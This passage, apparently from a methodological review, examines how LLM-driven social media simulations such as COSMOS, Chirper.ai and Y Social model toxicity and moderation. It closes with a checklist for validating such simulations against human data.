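On real platforms, such a correlation could arise because angry people seek out angry threads. COSMOS largely rules this out, since its users don't choose what to answer by its tone. But a reply still shares its topic with the text it answers. Suppose that half the texts concern contentious topics and have an average toxicity of 0.35, while the other half concern neutral topics and average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16 in each half. Even if every reply ignored the tone of the text above it, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them would be

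0.125² / (0.125² + 0.16²) = 0.38

The averages are invented, but they show that a correlation of about this size can arise without any influence. Fidone and colleagues could check this by calculating the correlation separately for each topic in the data they already have.

The instruction to consider the thread may also cause the correlation. A model that answers insults with insults may be following this instruction, which real users never receive. To test this, a researcher could remove the reference to the thread from the instruction, leave the thread in the prompt, and measure how far the correlation falls.

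Fidone and colleagues also ran a simulation with only the five most toxic users and the least toxic one. All six became more toxic than they had been among the full 30. This is better evidence of influence than the correlation, because the mix of topics was the same. People or models picked for extreme scores usually score closer to the average the next time, so chance should have made the five toxic users slightly milder. The same effect would have made the least toxic user more toxic even without any influence.

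The six-user experiment has other weaknesses. It was a single run, and each user wrote 250 texts instead of 50. It had no comparison group, such as six average users writing 250 texts each. It also kept the instruction to consider the thread.

COSMOS allows a stronger test because it produces moderated and unmoderated versions of a conversation with the same users, topic and random seed. In one published example, user 19 writes a toxic post, receives a warning and then writes a milder reply later in the thread. User 6 has received no warning but is also milder than in the unmoderated version when answering that reply, so the change in user 6's comment must come from the change in the thread. Every moderated run should contain many pairs like this, but Fidone and colleagues don't report the average change across them, which would show how strongly a user reacts to the tone of others.

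*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* ran a test of this kind with 200 pairs of discussions that differed only in whether the first user to reply was hostile or constructive. The other users all had the same neutral prompt, but their comments were more toxic in the hostile version. Toxicity can therefore spread between simulated users even when their instructions don't mention it. It also spread when later users saw a summary of the discussion that scored below the toxicity threshold. A simulator that summarizes long threads to save space could pass on hostility without a classifier flagging the summary.

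Some influence is realistic, since people also respond to insults with insults, but a simulation should also match how strong that influence is among people. Fidone and colleagues compare the effects of personality with those in PANDORA, but they have no human figure to compare with the 0.39. PANDORA couldn't easily provide one because it lacks complete threads.

### What COSMOS found about moderation

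*Personalized Interventions for Online Moderation* (Cresci, Trujillo and Fagni, 2022) proposed that platforms tailor their interventions to each user. Fidone and colleagues used COSMOS to test this idea. In one condition, every user who wrote a toxic text received the same polite warning about offensive language. In three others, the model played a moderator and wrote a message based on the user's profile and the offending text. The neutral version left the moderator's tone open, while one of the others required empathy and the other authority. The last four conditions banned users after a set number of toxic texts.

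The table gives approximate averages over the runs. The last column adjusts the change in total toxicity for the texts that the bans removed.

| Strategy | Total toxicity | Content lost | Average toxicity of remaining texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Personalized, neutral | −8% | 0% | −8% |
| Personalized, empathetic | −3% | 0% | −3% |
| Personalized, authoritative | −2% | 0% | −2% |
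| Ban after second toxic text | −52% | 45% | −13% |
| Ban after third | −38% | 32% | −9% |
| Ban after fifth | −22% | 16% | −7% |
| Ban after ninth | −6% | 4% | −2% |

Bans reduced total toxicity mostly by removing content of every kind, so the first column makes them look far more effective than messages. The strictest ban made the average remaining text only about 13% less toxic, compared with 8% for neutral personalized messages, which removed nothing.

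Across the five runs, generic warnings changed total toxicity by between −6% and +5%, and neutral personalized messages by between −11% and 0%. Fidone and colleagues report significant reductions from the neutral messages in four runs, but three of these are significant only at the 10% level. Comparing the messages within each run is more informative. The neutral messages did better than the generic warning in all five runs, by 6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 13 points better to 1 point worse. This is promising for personalized moderation, but every run used the same 30 profiles, so the result may not hold for other users.

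It's also unclear how toxic the full simulations were. Fidone and colleagues report that 45% of content was lost to the strictest ban, including a harmless fraction of 0.27. If that means 27% of all content, the other 18% lost was toxic, which is more than twice the 8% in the template test. But the ban let each user publish only two toxic texts, or at most 4% of all content, so it would have removed over 80% of the toxic texts. That contradicts the paper's statement that the ban was little better than random at picking out toxic texts. Publishing the number of toxic texts in each run would resolve this.

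### How the instruction affects these results

The choice of template could have changed the conclusions about moderation. Under the silent template, most runs would contain nothing to moderate, so a researcher might conclude that moderation is useless or that the forum doesn't need any.

The effect on bans is easy to estimate. Suppose that all 30 users are equally toxic and that each would write 50 texts, and ignore the replies that disappear along with a banned user's texts. With the toxic shares from the template test, a ban after the second toxic text would have these results:

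| Template | Toxic share | Texts before the ban, average per user | Content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.03% | 50 (almost no bans) | 0% |
| Calibrated | 8.12% | 23 | 53% |
| Permissive | 27.43% | 7 | 85% |

Every row applies the same rule, but it looks harmless with one template and destroys the forum with another. The actual loss in COSMOS was 45%, close to the estimate for the calibrated template. Much of what the simulation shows about bans therefore depends on how toxic the prompt makes the users.

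The effect of warnings depends even more directly on the prompt's wording, because the calibrated prompt tells users who have been warned to consider past moderation. An experiment in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* suggests how strongly a reminder can affect simulated users. It asked 500 Chirper.ai accounts with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. The half that first had to consider the harm it might cause were 43% less willing to share it than the other half. Nobody had warned or punished the accounts, so the prompt alone caused the difference, though the experiment measured only what they said they would do.

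COSMOS also keeps the latest warning in the simulated user's prompt for the rest of the simulation, while a real user may forget a warning within a week. It is surprising that the generic warning had so little effect even though it stayed in the prompt and the simulated user was explicitly told to consider it.

Personalized messages may have worked better for reasons unrelated to personalization. They could be up to 100 words long, compared with 34 for the generic warning, and they responded to a specific text. Three additional conditions would help to separate these explanations:

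- The user receives the warning, but the instruction doesn't mention past moderation.
- The user receives a message of the same length about something irrelevant, such as scheduled maintenance.
- The user receives a personalized message that the moderator wrote for somebody else.

If the third condition works as well as a message written for the right user, personalization isn't the cause.

A simulation could get the average effect of a moderation measure right and still miss the users it makes more toxic. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of warnings, removals and bans on real platforms, and concludes that no measure works equally well for all users. After platforms banned communities or prominent accounts, for example, many affected users left or became less toxic, but smaller groups temporarily became more toxic. Bans can also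 move bad behavior to other sites. In COSMOS, a banned user disappears, and the others don't know about the ban.

### Exposure and clustering on Chirper.ai

On Chirper.ai, every account is a language model, and these simulated users have interacted for months. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) studied about 75,000 of the accounts. Toxic replies were more likely after toxic posts, and accounts that had answered more posts were more likely to have written a toxic reply.

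The second finding is weak evidence of influence, because it would appear even if what the accounts read had no effect on them. An account whose replies are toxic 3% of the time, whatever post it answers, has a 78% chance of writing at least one toxic reply in 50 and a 99% chance in 150. The probability in the study also approached 100% at around 150 posts, and it rose with the number of harmless posts as well as toxic ones. An account's number of toxic replies was almost as strongly correlated with the number of harmless posts it had answered (0.745) as with the number of toxic ones (0.749). Both correlations probably reflect how active the account was.

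The probability rose faster with toxic posts than with harmless ones, which is better evidence. But the researchers could only observe posts that an account had chosen to answer, and ruder accounts may choose ruder posts. Comparing the same account's replies to toxic and harmless posts on the same topic would be more convincing.

Coppolillo and colleagues also checked whether the accounts' creators had asked for toxicity. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found no such request in the descriptions of about 68% of the accounts that wrote toxic replies. Gemini's prompt listed hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sexual content as examples of toxicity. A description such as "a grumpy man who has no patience for fools" might therefore count as harmless, so the true figure could be lower.

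The other Chirper.ai study looked at who follows whom. It used the assortativity coefficient, which is positive if toxic accounts tend to be connected to other toxic accounts, and zero if there is no such pattern:

| Toxic posts needed to count as toxic | Chirper.ai | People discussing news | People discussing the US midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| At least 4 | 0.100 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

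Toxic accounts on Chirper.ai clustered only about half as much as toxic people did. A simulation with this weakness could produce the right amount of toxicity but spread it too evenly across the network. It would then underestimate how much a platform could achieve by acting against a few hostile communities, and overestimate how much abuse the average user sees.

Posts by connected accounts became more alike over time, even among accounts that had started without any description. But the study is descriptive, as its authors acknowledge, so it can't show what caused the change.

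### Real differences between groups

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues simulated Twitter during the 2022 Italian election. They extended Y Social and ran 100 simulated users for 21 virtual days with each of two uncensored Llama models, repeating each combination of settings ten times. They gave every user a toxicity level based on a real person's tweets and prompted the model to write at that level. Tone and toxicity still varied less in the simulation than in the real data.

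The researchers then compared the toxicity of simulated replies within and between four political coalitions with the pattern in real replies. About 97% to 98% of the correlations were not statistically significant. The result within coalitions is weak evidence against the simulation, because each run's correlation uses only four numbers, and with four numbers even a correlation of 0.9 isn't significant. The comparison between coalitions is a fairer test because it uses twelve numbers, and the simulation did no better on it.

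One set of results that Composta and colleagues print in full shows a clearer problem. The values appear to be 95th percentiles of toxicity, averaged here over the four coalitions that each group replied to:

| Replies written by | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-left | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Five Star Movement | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Right | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Third Pole (centrist) | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Real supporters of all four coalitions were about equally toxic. Simulated supporters were all less toxic than the real ones, but those of the right were nearly twice as toxic as those of the centre-left. The model seems to have added a political stereotype that the real data doesn't support. These results come from the smaller Llama model with one combination of settings, so other models or settings may give different results.

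The simulated users' opinions also drifted toward neutral positions during the 21 days. If toxicity depends on disagreement, a simulation like this may become less toxic the longer it runs. Composta and colleagues used a single fixed prompt and recommend that future studies test other wordings.

The cyberbullying conversations that Kazemi and colleagues studied show similar problems with roles and timing. In the teenagers' role-play sessions, average toxicity was 0.27 for bullies, 0.24 for their supporters, 0.18 for the victims' supporters and 0.06 for victims. All three models also made bullies more toxic than victims. Grok-2 exaggerated the swearing as well, with profanity making up about 38% of its bullies' words, compared with 9% for the teenagers playing bullies.

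Toxicity in the teenagers' conversations was high at the start, peaked again around the middle and fell toward the end. Grok's conversations tended to move in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.33 over time. GPT-4o followed the real pattern best (0.55), just ahead of Llama (0.49). There were only ten real conversations, so the pattern could look different in a larger sample. Each model wrote whole conversations from one prompt, including the lines of all eleven characters, so the results may not show how a quarrel develops between separate simulated users.

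Human judges didn't reliably notice the exaggeration. Three annotators rated how believable the roles were on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which conversations were real. Grok's roles scored 4.71 and the teenagers' 4.51. On general realism, Grok scored lower than the teenagers, at 4.04 against 4.38. A caricature may convince readers because it makes each role easy to recognize, so such ratings can't replace a comparison with human data.

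### A checklist for running simulations

The first six checks need only the output of an ordinary run, so it makes sense to complete them before spending money on the last two.

1. **Overall toxicity.** Score the texts from the running simulation and repeat the comparison with human comments. A good result on separate texts is no substitute.
2. **Type of text.** Compare opening posts with opening posts and replies with replies. The Voat simulation shows that errors in the two can partly cancel out.
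3. **Users.** Check how many users write the toxic texts, and whether each one also writes harmless texts. If the profiles include politics, age or gender, compare the differences between these groups with real ones.
4. **Topics.** Calculate the toxic share for each topic. Abuse in threads about recipes is a warning sign even if the total is right.
5. **Reply depth.** Compare direct replies with replies further down the thread. Then calculate the correlation between texts and their replies within each topic, and do the same for complete human threads.
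6. **Time.** Compare the beginning of the simulation with the end. If toxicity is still rising or falling when the simulation stops, the result depends on when the researcher chose to stop it.
7. **Repeated runs.** Repeat the whole simulation with different random seeds, and at least once with new profiles. Report the results of every run, since an average can hide a strategy that made matters worse in two runs out of five.
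8. **A second instruction.** Write another instruction that also matches the human comments, and rerun the comparison behind the main conclusion. For COSMOS, this could mean an instruction that mentions neither the thread nor past moderation. Five runs without moderation, five with generic warnings and five with neutral personalized messages would take about 15 hours at the speed of the template test. If the personalized messages no longer did better, the original advantage would probably have come from the wording of the prompt.
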